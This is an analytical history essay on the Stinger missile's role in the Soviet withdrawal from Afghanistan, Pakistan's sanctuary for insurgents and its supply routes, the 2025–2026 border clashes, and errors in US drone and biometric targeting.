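On 25 September 1986 (some accounts say the 26th), about 35 mujahideen crept up to Jalalabad airfield. Mohammad Yousaf, the Pakistani officer who managed the supply of arms, described the ambush in *The Bear Trap*, which Safar Publishing quotes. The gunners fired five missiles at helicopters coming in to land. One fell to the ground without exploding, but by Yousaf's count three others each brought down a helicopter.

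Charlie Wilson, the Texas congressman who had pushed hardest to fund the war, thought everything changed that day. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, quotes him as saying that the mujahideen had never really won a set-piece battle before then and "never lost one afterwards". The second claim is wrong, because Soviet forces broke the mujahideen siege of Khost more than a year later.

Early reports described heavy aircraft losses. *Big Losses Of Soviet Planes Cited* (Ottaway, 1986) reported the State Department's claim that the rebels had shot down about one aircraft a day for three months, "an unprecedented rate". Diplomats cited in *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) gave a lower figure of one jet and up to 12 helicopters in three weeks.

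The best-known statistic, which Guinness World Records' *Most accurate human-portable anti-aircraft missile* repeats, is that the mujahideen hit their target 79 per cent of the time. It comes from a claim of 269 aircraft destroyed in 340 firings, which Weapons and Warfare attributes to the gunners. They had few ways to confirm a kill, since a damaged aircraft might fly out of sight and land. American officials did check how many missiles the mujahideen used. One told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that a unit had to show that it had fired one missile before it received another, but an empty launch tube couldn't show whether the missile had hit anything.

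Independent estimates are much lower. *Stinger missiles in Afghanistan*, a 1989 article that survives on an Indian defence forum, puts the hit rate in the 20 per cent range at best and total kills at 150 or fewer. It says simpler weapons still caused most of the losses.

A more careful case for the Stinger rests on its effect on pilots' behaviour rather than on the 79 per cent figure. A pilot who believes that any hillside may hide a Stinger will fly higher or stay away, whether or not the missile would have hit him. If enough pilots do this, ground troops lose much of their air support even though few aircraft are shot down.

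### What the losses show

Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, made the best-known argument against the Stinger's importance in *The Stinger Missile and U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (1999). He accepted that it had a strong effect at first, but argued that Soviet crews soon found ways around it and that Gorbachev had already decided to withdraw.

The available figures for aircraft losses cover different periods and do not all count the same aircraft.

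| Period | Aircraft lost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–85 | 320 to 750 | Soviet aircraft, all causes; CIA estimates |
| 1984–85 | Possibly more than 300 | Soviet aircraft, all causes; from the CIA's higher estimate |
| 1986 | Fewer than in 1985 | Soviet aircraft; preliminary CIA estimate using information up to 31 October |
| Mid-September to mid-December 1986 | About one a day | Soviet and Afghan government aircraft; State Department |
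| 1987–88 | 98 | Soviet aircraft, all causes; Soviet figures |
| Whole war | 451 | Soviet aircraft, all causes; Soviet figures |

The Soviet figures allow a rough comparison. Outside 1987 and 1988, the Soviets lost 353 aircraft, nearly all from 1980 to 1986, or about 50 a year. In 1987 and 1988 they lost an average of 49 a year. Helicopter losses fell from about 39 a year to 32, while plane losses rose from about 12 to 18. The earlier period includes the Stinger's first three months, which is too short a time to change the averages much.

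Moscow had reasons to understate its losses, but its figures fit the CIA's lower estimate quite well and are very hard to reconcile with the gunners' claim. If the mujahideen destroyed 269 aircraft with Stingers, well over a hundred must have belonged to the much smaller Afghan air force. The State Department's figure has a similar problem, because one aircraft a day for three months comes to about 90, nearly as many as the Soviet Union admitted losing in the next two years. Losses may have risen sharply in the autumn of 1986 and then fallen as crews adapted, as Kuperman describes.

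Steady losses don't prove that the missile had no effect. If crews flew dangerous missions less often after 1986, each one could have become more dangerous while the yearly total stayed the same.

### How Soviet crews adapted

Soviet aircrews had some protection before the first Stinger arrived. They dropped flares when they entered a combat zone, and the Mi-24, the main attack helicopter, had exhaust shrouds that cooled the gases and made them harder to detect. By early November 1986 pilots were also using evasive manoeuvres when they took off and landed.

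Crews later also used more flares and fitted beacons that pulsed infrared to confuse the missile's sensor. Helicopters flew at night, when gunners could not easily see them, or so low that gunners had only a few seconds to fire. Soviet special forces hunted for a missile to study, and their commanders promised the country's highest decoration to whoever brought back the first one. They captured some early in 1987. National Security Journal attributes better countermeasures to these captures and puts losses in 1988 at fewer than 50 aircraft.

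Flying higher gave planes less protection in Afghanistan because a Stinger's maximum height is measured from the gunner, who might be high on a mountain. In August 1987 a Stinger damaged the tail of a transport flying above 6,400 metres near Gardez, which is about 2,300 metres above sea level. The crew landed at Kabul, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Antonov An-12BP, Thursday 13 August 1987*. Another transport had landed there in December 1986 with an engine on fire, after one man had jumped too low for his parachute to open. A gunner watching either aircraft might have honestly but wrongly reported a kill.

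Flying higher also made the aircraft less useful. In Papers Past's *Afghan rebels shoot down more aircraft*, an American official, Robert Peck, describes pilots flying higher, bombing less effectively and apparently avoiding some areas. The Stinger's main achievement may well have been missed targets and cancelled flights, which are much harder to count than wrecks. But the Soviet air force could still support a large operation such as the one at Khost.

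Kuperman reports that the mujahideen had almost stopped firing Stingers by 1988, and he takes this as a sign that the countermeasures worked. It could also mean that aircraft were staying out of range, in which case the missile was still protecting people on the ground. Soviet troops began leaving that May, which also gave mujahideen commanders good reason to save an expensive weapon for later.

Hundreds of missiles were left over. In the early 1990s the CIA tried to buy them back, often for more than they had cost, but its offers drove up the price. It recovered some, while others reached foreign governments and armed groups. US intelligence thought the Taliban still had about 100 in October 2001, and American transports flew high and at night for the rest of that year because of the danger from such missiles.

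### When Moscow decided to leave

Soviet leaders were looking for a way out of Afghanistan before Gorbachev took power. The Bukovsky Archive's *Withdrawal from Afghanistan (10 March ’83, Pb §6)* (2016) shows that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed a possible withdrawal in early 1983. According to History News Network's review of a book by the historian Artemy Kalinovsky, exit plans existed by 1982, but Moscow could take its time.

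Within days of becoming leader in March 1985, Gorbachev told Babrak Karmal that Soviet troops could not stay forever. In October he warned Karmal more bluntly that by the summer of 1986 the Afghans would have to defend their revolution themselves, with Soviet weapons but without Soviet soldiers. The Politburo approved this policy the same month, eleven months before the first Stingers arrived.

In February 1986 Gorbachev publicly called the war a "bleeding wound", and in May Moscow replaced Karmal as party leader with Najibullah. In July Gorbachev announced the withdrawal of six regiments, which should have removed 7,000 to 8,000 men. The CIA called it a sham because the force shrank by fewer than 2,000.

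The Politburo discussed the war again on 13 November 1986, seven weeks after the ambush at Jalalabad. According to the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes (excerpt)* (1986), Gorbachev wanted half the troops out in 1987 and the rest in 1988. He presented this as a way to carry out the October 1985 policy, which had made no progress. Nobody in the minutes mentions Stingers or aircraft losses.

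Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, said that the army had solved every military problem it was given but had achieved no result, because the Kabul government could not establish its authority in the places Soviet soldiers took. Some 50,000 Soviet troops could not close the border. He put Kabul's own forces at 295,000 soldiers, police and security men, nearly three times the rough estimate used earlier for the force ratio. By his figures, Soviet and Kabul forces together had about 30 men for every 1,000 inhabitants, well above the supposed minimum, and were still not winning. *Politburo on Afghanistan* (Chernyaev, 1986), the notes Gorbachev's aide took at the meeting, records Akhromeyev's admission that most Afghans now supported the other side.

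These minutes are excerpts, so they can't prove that Stingers never came up. Seven weeks was also a short time for a new weapon to influence Soviet leaders. But they had already made leaving their goal a year earlier.

Moscow then fell behind on the 1987 half of the timetable. In February, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Politburo that withdrawal was "the only correct solution" (Wilson Center's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987)). But most of the troops stayed all year while Moscow tried to arrange a settlement that would leave Najibullah in power. On 8 February 1988, Gorbachev announced that withdrawal would begin on 15 May if the peace talks in Geneva succeeded.

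Those talks, which the United Nations had mediated since 1982, produced the Geneva Accords on 14 April 1988. Afghanistan and Pakistan promised not to interfere in each other's affairs and to let refugees return, with the United States and the Soviet Union as guarantors. Half the Soviet troops were to leave by 15 August and the rest by 15 February 1989, the day the last of them left. The mujahideen took no part in the talks. The United States reserved the right to keep arming them as long as the Soviet Union armed the Afghan government, so the war continued after the accords ended the Soviet occupation.

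American intelligence agencies thought Moscow would start withdrawing its troops in 1988 even without an agreement. Their estimate, the CIA's *USSR* (1988), attributed the decision to the harm the war was doing to Gorbachev's plans at home and abroad, and to his pessimism about building an Afghan government that could survive. Its main judgements do not mention Stingers, though the missiles could have added to that pessimism. The agencies were not always right, since they expected Najibullah's government to fall soon after the troops left, and it lasted three more years.

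### Whether the missile hastened the exit

The best reply to Kuperman is that Gorbachev's wish to withdraw in October 1985 did not mean he was ready to do it. He also wanted to keep a friendly government in Kabul, and the two aims conflicted. As late as February 1987, the CIA believed he was not ready to give up on that government. According to this reply, the Stinger helped persuade him that more fighting would not secure it.

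An American official told the Los Angeles Times in March 1988 that he doubted the Soviets would be leaving without the Stinger. Diplomats in Islamabad were more cautious. According to a press report in the CIA's files, they called pressure from Stingers one factor that might push Moscow towards a settlement. Kunkle (2023), in *The Cobra and the Mongoose*, accepts that the weapon was effective but thinks it had little or no influence on the decision to withdraw.

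The cautious view is hard to rule out, but it has two weaknesses. First, the burden it relies on can't have been mainly financial. Replacing the helicopters lost in 1985, before any Stingers arrived, cost about 35 per cent of what the Soviet military spent on buying helicopters that year, and the CIA still thought the Soviet Union could afford the war. Second, Moscow fell behind its own withdrawal timetable in 1987, when the missile was new and plentiful. Gorbachev might have waited even longer without it, but the evidence can't show how much longer, if at all.

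The Stinger probably saved many Afghan lives and made the Soviet army's last two years in Afghanistan harder. It did not cause the decision to leave, which Gorbachev had made in principle before Reagan approved sending the missiles. Soviet control of the air also would not have given the Kabul government the authority that Akhromeyev said it lacked in the provinces.

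## Sanctuary in Pakistan and supply across the border

The weapons that reached the mujahideen, including Stinger missiles, came over the border from Pakistan, where the Soviet army could not follow. After 2001, the Taliban used Pakistan in much the same way against the United States.

### What a border changes

An occupier can wear down insurgents only if the insurgents lose people faster than they replace them. A sanctuary helps insurgents replace them and protects the leaders who know how to run the organisation. Insurgents can also limit their losses by going home for a while. Taliban fighting usually dropped in winter, and commanders came back from Pakistan in spring with new men and money.

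The 40th Army was too small to seal the border with Pakistan. If it had put all its 110,000 soldiers on the 2,600-kilometre Durand Line, it would have had 42 men per kilometre, or 14 at a time in three shifts. In 1957 France built an electrified fence between Algeria and Tunisia and used about 80,000 soldiers to guard a few hundred kilometres. Few insurgents got through afterwards, but France still left Algeria five years later. Guarding the Durand Line at the French density would have taken at least 450,000 soldiers, four times the whole Soviet force.

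The alternative is to attack the sanctuary, which the Soviet Union had once done successfully in Afghanistan. Around 1930 the Basmachi, rebels from Soviet Central Asia, had bases in northern Afghanistan. Soviet troops raided them there, and in 1931 the Afghan king, Nadir Shah, drove their leader Ibrahim Bek back across the border, where Soviet forces captured him. Nadir Shah was weak and had no powerful ally against Moscow, but Pakistan had American backing in the 1980s and nuclear weapons by 2001. During the Soviet war, Soviet and Afghan aircraft bombed Pakistani border areas, and bombs that Pakistan blamed on Afghan agents killed hundreds in its cities, but the camps stayed open.

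### The arms pipeline of the 1980s

President Jimmy Carter approved secret non-military aid to the Afghan rebels in July 1979, nearly six months before the Soviet invasion, and added weapons after it. The American budgets were classified, so published figures are reconstructions. The usual figures, found in histories such as Steve Coll's *Ghost Wars*, are $20–30 million in 1980, $250 million in the 1985 fiscal year, $470 million in 1986 and $630 million in 1987. Saudi Arabia agreed to match the American money, which would bring the 1987 total to more than $1.2 billion.

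The CIA spent much of this on hard-to-trace Soviet-type weapons from China and Egypt. Most arrived by ship at Karachi, Pakistan's main port, where Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the Pakistani military's spy agency, took over. Mohammad Yousaf, who ran the ISI's Afghan operations from 1983 to 1987, describes the rest of the chain in *The Bear Trap*. Trains carried the weapons to depots near Rawalpindi and Quetta. ISI trucks then took them to the warehouses of seven Afghan resistance parties, mostly around Peshawar. The parties distributed them to their commanders, whose men moved them over the passes with hired trucks, mules, horses and camels. A journey to the far north could take weeks. By Yousaf's account, deliveries grew from about 10,000 tons in 1983 to 65,000 in 1987.

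Pakistan decided who got the weapons. Its military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, insisted that the CIA deal with the ISI and let the ISI deal with the Afghans. The ISI armed only the seven parties Pakistan recognised, all of them Sunni, so a commander inside Afghanistan had to join one to get regular supplies. According to Yousaf, Gulbuddin Hekmatyar's Islamist party received 18–20 per cent of the weapons in 1987, the largest share of the seven. The four Islamist parties together received about 70 per cent, while the smallest of the three traditionalist parties received 3–5 per cent.

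Yousaf said he rewarded parties for fighting well. His critics thought the ISI preferred Islamists because they cared less than Afghan nationalists about recovering Pashtun land from Pakistan. Yousaf's explanation is hard to reconcile with the record of Hekmatyar, whose men spent much of the war fighting other mujahideen, especially Massoud's. The CIA could have pressed for the weapons to be distributed differently, but it mainly wanted to hurt the Soviet army and had no other way to deliver weapons on this scale.

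The depots were vulnerable to accident or sabotage. On 10 April 1988 the ISI's main ammunition store, at Ojhri on the edge of Rawalpindi, blew up. The explosion destroyed about 10,000 tons of munitions and sent rockets into the city, killing around 100 people. The donors replaced the stock.

### The evidence on Pakistan and the Taliban

After 2001 the Taliban's leadership council became known as the Quetta Shura. The allied Haqqani network, a family-led force responsible for many of the worst attacks in Kabul, was based in North Waziristan, in Pakistan's tribal areas. Its founder, Jalaluddin Haqqani, had been one of the ISI's favourite commanders in the 1980s. American drones struck the tribal areas hundreds of times but almost never struck Quetta or the surrounding province.

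Most outside analysts accepted that Taliban leaders lived in Pakistan, but they disagreed about whether the ISI merely tolerated them, a few officers helped them, or the state directed them. Matt Waldman, then a fellow at Harvard, made the boldest claims in *The Sun in the Sky* (2010). He separately interviewed nine insurgent commanders in or near Kabul and Kandahar between February and May 2010, and also spoke to ten former senior Taliban officials. An Afghan assistant interviewed six more insurgents, three of them in Quetta.

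The commanders said the ISI provided training, money, ammunition and shelter. Almost all the Taliban commanders believed the agency was represented on the Quetta Shura, and a former Taliban deputy minister said three to seven ISI officials attended as observers. Waldman concluded that supporting the insurgency was official ISI policy and that the agency had even more control over the Haqqanis.

The interviews are much better evidence of supplies and training than of who sat on the council. Field commanders would know where their ammunition came from, but few would have attended a leadership meeting, and one said only that he had "heard" of ISI members there. Separate interviews ruled out a story agreed beforehand, but not a widespread rumour. Waldman acknowledged that nobody could conclusively verify the findings. Some of his interviewees thought the Taliban kept some independence, and a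 political analyst in Kandahar said the movement needed Pakistan's support "but is not their puppet".

Pakistan rejected the paper. Ali's *What's Wrong With This Picture* mentions "vehement denials" from Islamabad and singles out the paper's allegation that President Asif Ali Zardari had visited captured Taliban in prison. That allegation is the weakest part of the paper, since Zardari, a civilian president, had little control over the ISI and an obvious interest in not being seen at the prison.

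Official statements strengthen the general case. In February 2010 the US director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, told the Senate that Islamabad considered militant groups "an important part of its strategic arsenal" against India. In September 2011, days after an attack on the US embassy in Kabul, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Haqqani network a "veritable arm" of the ISI. Pakistan's army chief, Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, said the accusation was not based on facts, and some American officials thought Mullen had overstated the ISI's control.

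Later admissions from Pakistan are harder to dismiss. Pervez Musharraf, president until 2008, told the *Guardian* in 2015 that Pakistan's intelligence service had been in contact with Taliban groups because it wanted a way to counter India. In March 2016 Sartaj Aziz, the prime minister's foreign affairs adviser, said in Washington that his country had some influence over the Taliban because the group's leaders and their families lived in Pakistan and used its hospitals. Two months later an American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, as he drove through Pakistan's Balochistan province.

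Living in Pakistan also exposed Taliban leaders to pressure from its government. In February 2010 Pakistani officers arrested Abdul Ghani Baradar, the movement's second-in-command, in Karachi. Waldman reports that Baradar had been in contact with the Afghan government and reads the arrest as punishment for negotiating without Pakistan's permission. Some American officials described it as a lucky result of a joint raid. Pakistan held him until 2018 and released him when the United States wanted him for peace talks. His superior, Mullah Omar, may have been less exposed. The Dutch journalist Bette Dam concluded that Omar hid in southern Afghanistan until his death in 2013, though Afghan officials said he died in Karachi.

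### Pakistan's reasons

Pakistan's army had feared for decades being caught between India and a pro-Indian Afghanistan. It had lost East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in a war with India in 1971. A friendly or weak government in Kabul would reduce that danger, and an Islamist one was less likely to revive Afghan claims to the Pashtun lands on Pakistan's side of the Durand Line.

The American-backed republic looked bad to Islamabad. India had four regional consulates in Afghanistan and had promised about $1.2 billion in aid. It had paid out $662 million of that by 2009, according to Afghan figures. In December 2009, President Obama announced that American troops would start leaving in July 2011. Anyone in Islamabad who expected a struggle for power after the Americans left had a good reason to keep an Afghan ally in reserve.

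The policy harmed Pakistanis as well as Afghans. A separate movement, the Pakistani Taliban or TTP, formed in 2007 and turned on the Pakistani state, which fought it while still sheltering the Afghan Taliban. Tens of thousands of Pakistanis died in the violence. Pakistan kept to its policy anyway, which suggests how seriously its generals took the Indian threat and why American money did little to change the policy.

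### The road from Karachi

The United States also needed Pakistan's roads. Iran was closed to American supplies, so most sea freight for the war landed at Karachi and continued by truck through Torkham, at the Khyber Pass, or Chaman, on the road to Kandahar. The *Second Interim Report* (2025) of the Afghanistan War Commission, a congressional inquiry, provisionally describes Pakistan as having both provided these routes and "leveraged" them.

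From 2009 the Pentagon developed an alternative, the Northern Distribution Network, which carried goods by rail from Baltic ports through Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan to the Afghan border. Trucks bound for Kabul then had to cross the Salang Pass on the same road that had supplied the 40th Army.

On 26 November 2011, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at border posts near Salala, after a confused exchange of fire. Pakistan closed both crossings to NATO supplies for seven months. NATO forces didn't run short of essentials, because trains from the north and aircraft already carried much of their cargo. But in January 2012 the Pentagon put the cost of the other routes at $104 million a month, compared with $17 million for the same traffic through Pakistan.

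In the negotiations over reopening the crossings, Pakistan asked for as much as $5,000 per truck, up from about $250. It reopened them in July 2012 without the new fee, after Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said she was sorry for the soldiers' deaths. Washington soon released more than $1 billion in delayed military payments to Pakistan.

An extra $87 million a month was about 1 per cent of what the United States was then spending on the war, so cost alone can't explain its caution. The countries along the northern route also restricted military cargo and could close the route for their own reasons, so using it replaced part of the dependence on Pakistan with dependence on Russia and Uzbekistan. Pakistan had also left its airspace open throughout the closure. If the United States had lost access to that airspace, aircraft from the Persian Gulf would have needed a very long detour.

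The supply route therefore limited how hard Washington could press Pakistan, but it was probably not the main limit. By 2018 only about 14,000 American troops needed supplies, and President Trump suspended most security aid to Pakistan. CSIS's *The Insurgent Sanctuary in Pakistan* found that he had nonetheless failed to change Pakistan's behaviour, as Bush and Obama had before him. Even with smaller convoys, Washington still wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and did not want to destabilise a nuclear-armed state of some 200 million people.

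### Sanctuary in other wars

*How Insurgencies End*, Connable and Libicki's RAND study of 89 modern insurgencies, provides the best-known figures on sanctuary. It separates voluntary sanctuary, which a host country gave or tolerated, from places insurgents used because the host could not remove them.

| | No sanctuary | Involuntary sanctuary | Voluntary sanctuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government won | 13 | 3 | 12 |
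| Insurgents won | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Mixed outcome | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Still going on at the time of the study | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Insurgents' share of clear victories | 19% | 50% | 63% |

Support from foreign states shows a similar pattern. Insurgents with a state sponsor won about two decided wars for every one they lost. Those whose sponsor withdrew completely won about one for every four they lost, and those who never had a sponsor won 3 and lost 18. Governments gained much less from outside help, and those with foreign troops or air support did no better than those that fought alone.

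Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill, also at RAND, found an even closer link in *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), a study of 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. Governments won only eight, and those were the only ones in which the insurgents could not keep obtaining people, weapons, money, intelligence and sanctuary. But an insurgency that can replace everything it loses is by definition not close to defeat, so the measure partly describes the result it is supposed to explain.

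Both studies also have trouble separating cause from effect, because sponsors choose whom to support. If sponsors prefer groups that look likely to win, those groups would have won more often even without help. Sponsors may also drop groups that are already losing, which would make withdrawal look more damaging than it is. The bias may be smaller than it seems, since Idean Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham (2011) found that moderately strong rebels were the most likely to get foreign support, because the weakest had little to offer a sponsor and the strongest had less need of one. The CIA also did not expect the mujahideen to win in 1980, and backed them to make the occupation expensive.

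Communist insurgents in the Greek civil war depended on camps and supplies in Yugoslavia until July 1949, when Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, closed the border. He did so mainly because the insurgents had sided with Stalin in his quarrel with Yugoslavia, rather than because they were losing, so the case partly separates the effect of losing a sanctuary from the effect of already losing the war. The insurgents were beaten within months. But the Greek army had improved greatly by then, and the insurgents had made themselves easier to attack by trying to hold ground. The border closure probably hastened their defeat, though nobody can say by how much.

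Connable and Libicki thought that losing its sanctuary in Pakistan would deprive the Taliban of recruits, supplies and a place to recover in winter. But they thought the loss would make little difference without an active campaign in southern and eastern Afghanistan, because the Taliban could move back there.

### How much the republic's failings mattered

That condition leads to the main objection to blaming Pakistan, which is that the Taliban could use their sanctuary so well only because the Afghan republic governed so badly. Corrupt police, biased courts and predatory local strongmen gave many people reasons to help the insurgents or at least not to report them. Pakistani officials often made this argument in their own defence, but many people with no interest in defending Pakistan agreed. CSIS considers sanctuary critical but also lists Afghan governance failures, American and NATO mistakes,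 foreign donors and the drug trade among the causes of the long war. The commission's provisional themes include corruption that weakened public trust and Afghan institutions that depended on foreigners.

The location of the Taliban's gains also supports the objection. The Taliban briefly captured Kunduz, in the far north, in 2015. Four of the first five provincial capitals they took in August 2021 were also in the north, across the Hindu Kush from their bases in Pakistan. They had recruited Uzbeks and Tajiks there who had their own complaints about officials and militias. Besides, 12 of the governments in the RAND table beat insurgents who had a voluntary sanctuary.

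That doesn't make sanctuary secondary. In 2002 the Taliban were scattered and unpopular in much of the country, and their leaders needed somewhere to rebuild. Without the sanctuary in Pakistan, a bad government might have faced a dozen local revolts, which it could have bought off or crushed separately. Instead, the same grievances fed one national movement whose leaders the Americans could seldom reach. The republic's failings probably explain more of the Taliban's recruitment, while Pakistan probably explains more of their early survival and later unity. A better government might have made the sanctuary much less useful, but only if it had been in place before the Taliban returned in strength, around 2006.

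### The border since October 2025

In Pakistan's view, the Taliban victory moved the sanctuary to the Afghan side of the border. Islamabad says TTP leaders and fighters shelter in Afghanistan and attack from there. Kabul denies this and calls the violence Pakistan's internal problem, much as Islamabad used to answer Washington. United Nations findings support Pakistan's accusation, according to La Verità's *Pakistan e Afghanistan, tornano gli scontri al confine* (2026). Some of the American weapons left behind in 2021 have also reached the TTP, as Dawn's *Equipment, weapons left behind by US in Afghanistan* (2025) reports.

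Serious fighting began in October 2025, when the Taliban government blamed Pakistan for explosions in Kabul and its forces attacked Pakistani border posts. Qatar and Turkey arranged a ceasefire that month, but clashes and Pakistani airstrikes resumed. About three months of relative calm ended in September 2026 after an attack on a police compound in Kohat, in north-western Pakistan. The attack killed 17 police and six civilians, according to Arab News' *Pakistan says several Afghan Taliban killed, base camp destroyed in border clash*.

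Pakistan bombed Afghanistan again later that month. Further strikes on 1 October killed at least 10 civilians in Kunar and Helmand, according to UN figures in Khaama Press' *Kabul Reports Clashes With Pakistani Forces Along Durand Line in Paktia*. Pakistan said those strikes were aimed at militant hideouts. Ground fighting followed in Kurram on 17 October and near Torkham on 28 October and 1 November.

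Each government's claims about the other's losses are unreliable. Pakistan said it had killed 13 Taliban personnel in one September clash, but Kabul denied it (Ahmed and Afghan, 2026, *13 Afghan Taliban personnel killed in overnight border clash, Pakistan says*). The civilian toll is better documented. By September, the UN mission in Afghanistan had recorded more than 1,100 civilians killed or injured there by cross-border violence in 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Pakistani forces, Afghan Taliban exchange fire after militants attempt to infiltrate Pakistan*).

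Pakistan, which others once asked to end militant sanctuaries on its own soil, has now tried most of the remedies for sanctuaries across the border. It has fenced nearly the whole border since 2017, bombed suspected camps, and restricted traffic at the crossings so severely that trade has fallen by 95 per cent, according to La Verità, citing NPR. Khaama Press' *Clashes Reported Near Torkham Between Taliban* (2026) reports that more than 600,000 Afghans returned through Torkham alone between January and early October 2026, many of them under pressure from Pakistan's campaign to expel migrants.

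The fence and the bombing have not stopped the attacks, though there might have been more without them. A Pakistani research institute counted 225 attacks in September, the third monthly rise in a row, according to BOL News' *Pakistan Army strikes Afghan Taliban posts after infiltration attempt* (2026). Pakistan is finding the border hard to close even though it has a large army and does not have to send it overseas.

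Talks mediated by China, Turkey and Qatar failed to settle the dispute. At the end of October the Taliban's spokesman accused Pakistan of rejecting dialogue. A day later Pakistan welcomed an American offer to mediate but wanted a clear Taliban commitment to act against militants first, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan welcomes US mediation, urges Afghan Taliban to address security concerns* (2026). On 23 November the Pakistani journalist Kamran Yousaf reported that Kabul was likely to take steps to address Pakistan's concerns (*Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure*, 2026). The next day a former Pakistani envoy, Mansoor Ahmad Khan, was still urging Islamabad to negotiate (Ariana News, *Former Pakistani envoy urges Islamabad to pursue dialogue with Afghanistan*, 2026).

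## Drones, biometrics and surveillance in the US war

American troops could not follow the Taliban and al-Qaeda into Pakistan's tribal areas, so the United States hunted their leaders there mainly with armed drones. It flew the same drones over Afghanistan, where it also had surveillance tools that the Soviet army had lacked. By 2011 American forces could film a town continuously for hours, trace a phone to a single compound, and compare a stranger's fingerprints with a database in West Virginia.

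### What American forces could see

A Predator drone fired a missile in Kandahar province on 7 October 2001, the first night of the war. The Reaper, a larger, later model, carried bombs as well as missiles and could circle for most of a day. Its crew saw a small patch of ground in detail but little of the area around it. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, calls this the "soda straw effect" in The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*.

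Other cameras covered more ground. The army flew white helium balloons, about 35 metres long, on cables above scores of bases. Their cameras watched the nearby roads day and night. In 2011 the Air Force introduced Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras under a Reaper drone that filmed an area several kilometres across. After a bomb went off, analysts could run the recording backwards and follow a vehicle to the house it had come from. People appeared as a few pixels, so analysts could track them but not identify them.

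Phones helped to fill that gap. A system called GILGAMESH imitated a phone mast so that handsets would connect to it, which let it locate their SIM cards. The Taliban understood the danger, and in 2008 they began ordering phone companies to switch off their masts at night. They attacked some that stayed on.

Soldiers also used handheld devices to record the faces, irises and fingerprints of prisoners, people applying for jobs at bases, and villagers they met on patrol. The *New York Times* reported in July 2011 that the military had records of about 1.1 million Afghans, including roughly one in six men of fighting age. According to Annie Jacobsen's *First Platoon* (2021), the Pentagon wanted to enrol 80 per cent of the population, or about 25 million people. Later totals are uncertain, partly because Afghan ministries were building their own databases.

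A soldier could send a new scan to the Pentagon's central database. In 2016 a reply took between five minutes and four hours, depending on the priority of the request, according to Army officials quoted in GAO's *DOD Biometrics and Forensics* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors. The Army had built a regional system to return results within three minutes, but its own testers found that it gave inconsistent results about whether a person matched, and that troops lost confidence in it. The Army said in May 2017 that it had fixed the main faults, but Marine Corps officials said the results were still incomplete.

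### From a phone signal to a missile

American special forces organised their manhunts as a cycle they called "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse". They found a suspect, fixed his location, and captured or killed him. They then searched his phones and papers, or questioned him, for leads to the next suspect. Capturing a suspect was therefore more useful for finding the next one than killing him.

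Leaked documents from Operation Haymaker, a campaign in the north-eastern provinces of Kunar and Nuristan, describe one case in unusual detail. On 30 October 2012 officers asked for permission to kill Qari Munib, whom they described as a Taliban subcommander in Kunar's Pech district. The request required analysts to link a phone signal to Munib, keep him in continuous view on video, and identify him by sight within 24 hours of the strike. The risk to bystanders also had to be low. The officers rated their confidence between nine and ten on a scale from one to ten.

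Within a week, interceptors picked up a signal from a compound where Munib was known to sleep. A Reaper drone filmed five men there, and analysts matched the signal to a man in a robe and white cap. He walked up a ridge with two others, went back inside and came out again. The crew fired, then watched people gather his remains.

The storyboard of the strike still listed Munib's death as awaiting confirmation. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed him in an operation the day before. The Intercept suggests that NATO may have disguised a drone strike as a joint operation, or that the missile may have killed someone else and troops found Munib later.

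A phone signal identifies a SIM card. To justify a killing, analysts must then link the card to a name, the name to a role in the insurgency, and the signal to one of the people on their screen. They can make a mistake at any of these steps, as they did in the northern province of Takhar on 2 September 2010.

That day an air strike hit a car that special forces believed was carrying Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. Kate Clark, a researcher, interviewed survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers from the unit responsible. In *The Takhar attack* (2011), she concluded that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. He was campaigning for a relative in the parliamentary election, and nine fellow campaigners died with him.

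emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, a blog post that quotes Clark's full report, gives the chain of reasoning. A prisoner's information led the unit to Amin, who was the prisoner's relative, and analysts mapped the phones in contact with his. One belonged to someone in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that Amin had taken over this person's SIM card and was calling himself Zabet Amanullah. In fact the phone's user was Zabet Amanullah, a well-known local figure whose biography nobody in the unit had checked.

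The NATO command called its intelligence "extremely accurate" in a statement carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service. According to Clark's report, published by the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a special forces officer told her that the unit had been "targeting the telephones" rather than tracking names. The command never accepted that it had killed the wrong man, despite overwhelming evidence that it had. Michael Semple, a researcher at Harvard, interviewed Amin in Pakistan after his supposed death. Amin said he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike.

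The unit had tracked its target for months. After the analysts attached the wrong name to the phone, they learned more about Amanullah each week and recorded it as information about Amin.

### Why a small error rate produces many false matches

Errors also multiply when a surveillance system searches a whole population for a small number of people. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 50,000 are insurgent fighters. A system flags 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for Afghanistan.

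| | Fighters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adults | 50,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Flagged | 47,500 | 99,500 |
| Not flagged | 2,500 | 9,850,500 |

The system flags 147,000 people, about two-thirds of whom are not fighters. A soldier who knew only that it clears 99 per cent of non-fighters might assume that anyone it flags is almost certainly a fighter.

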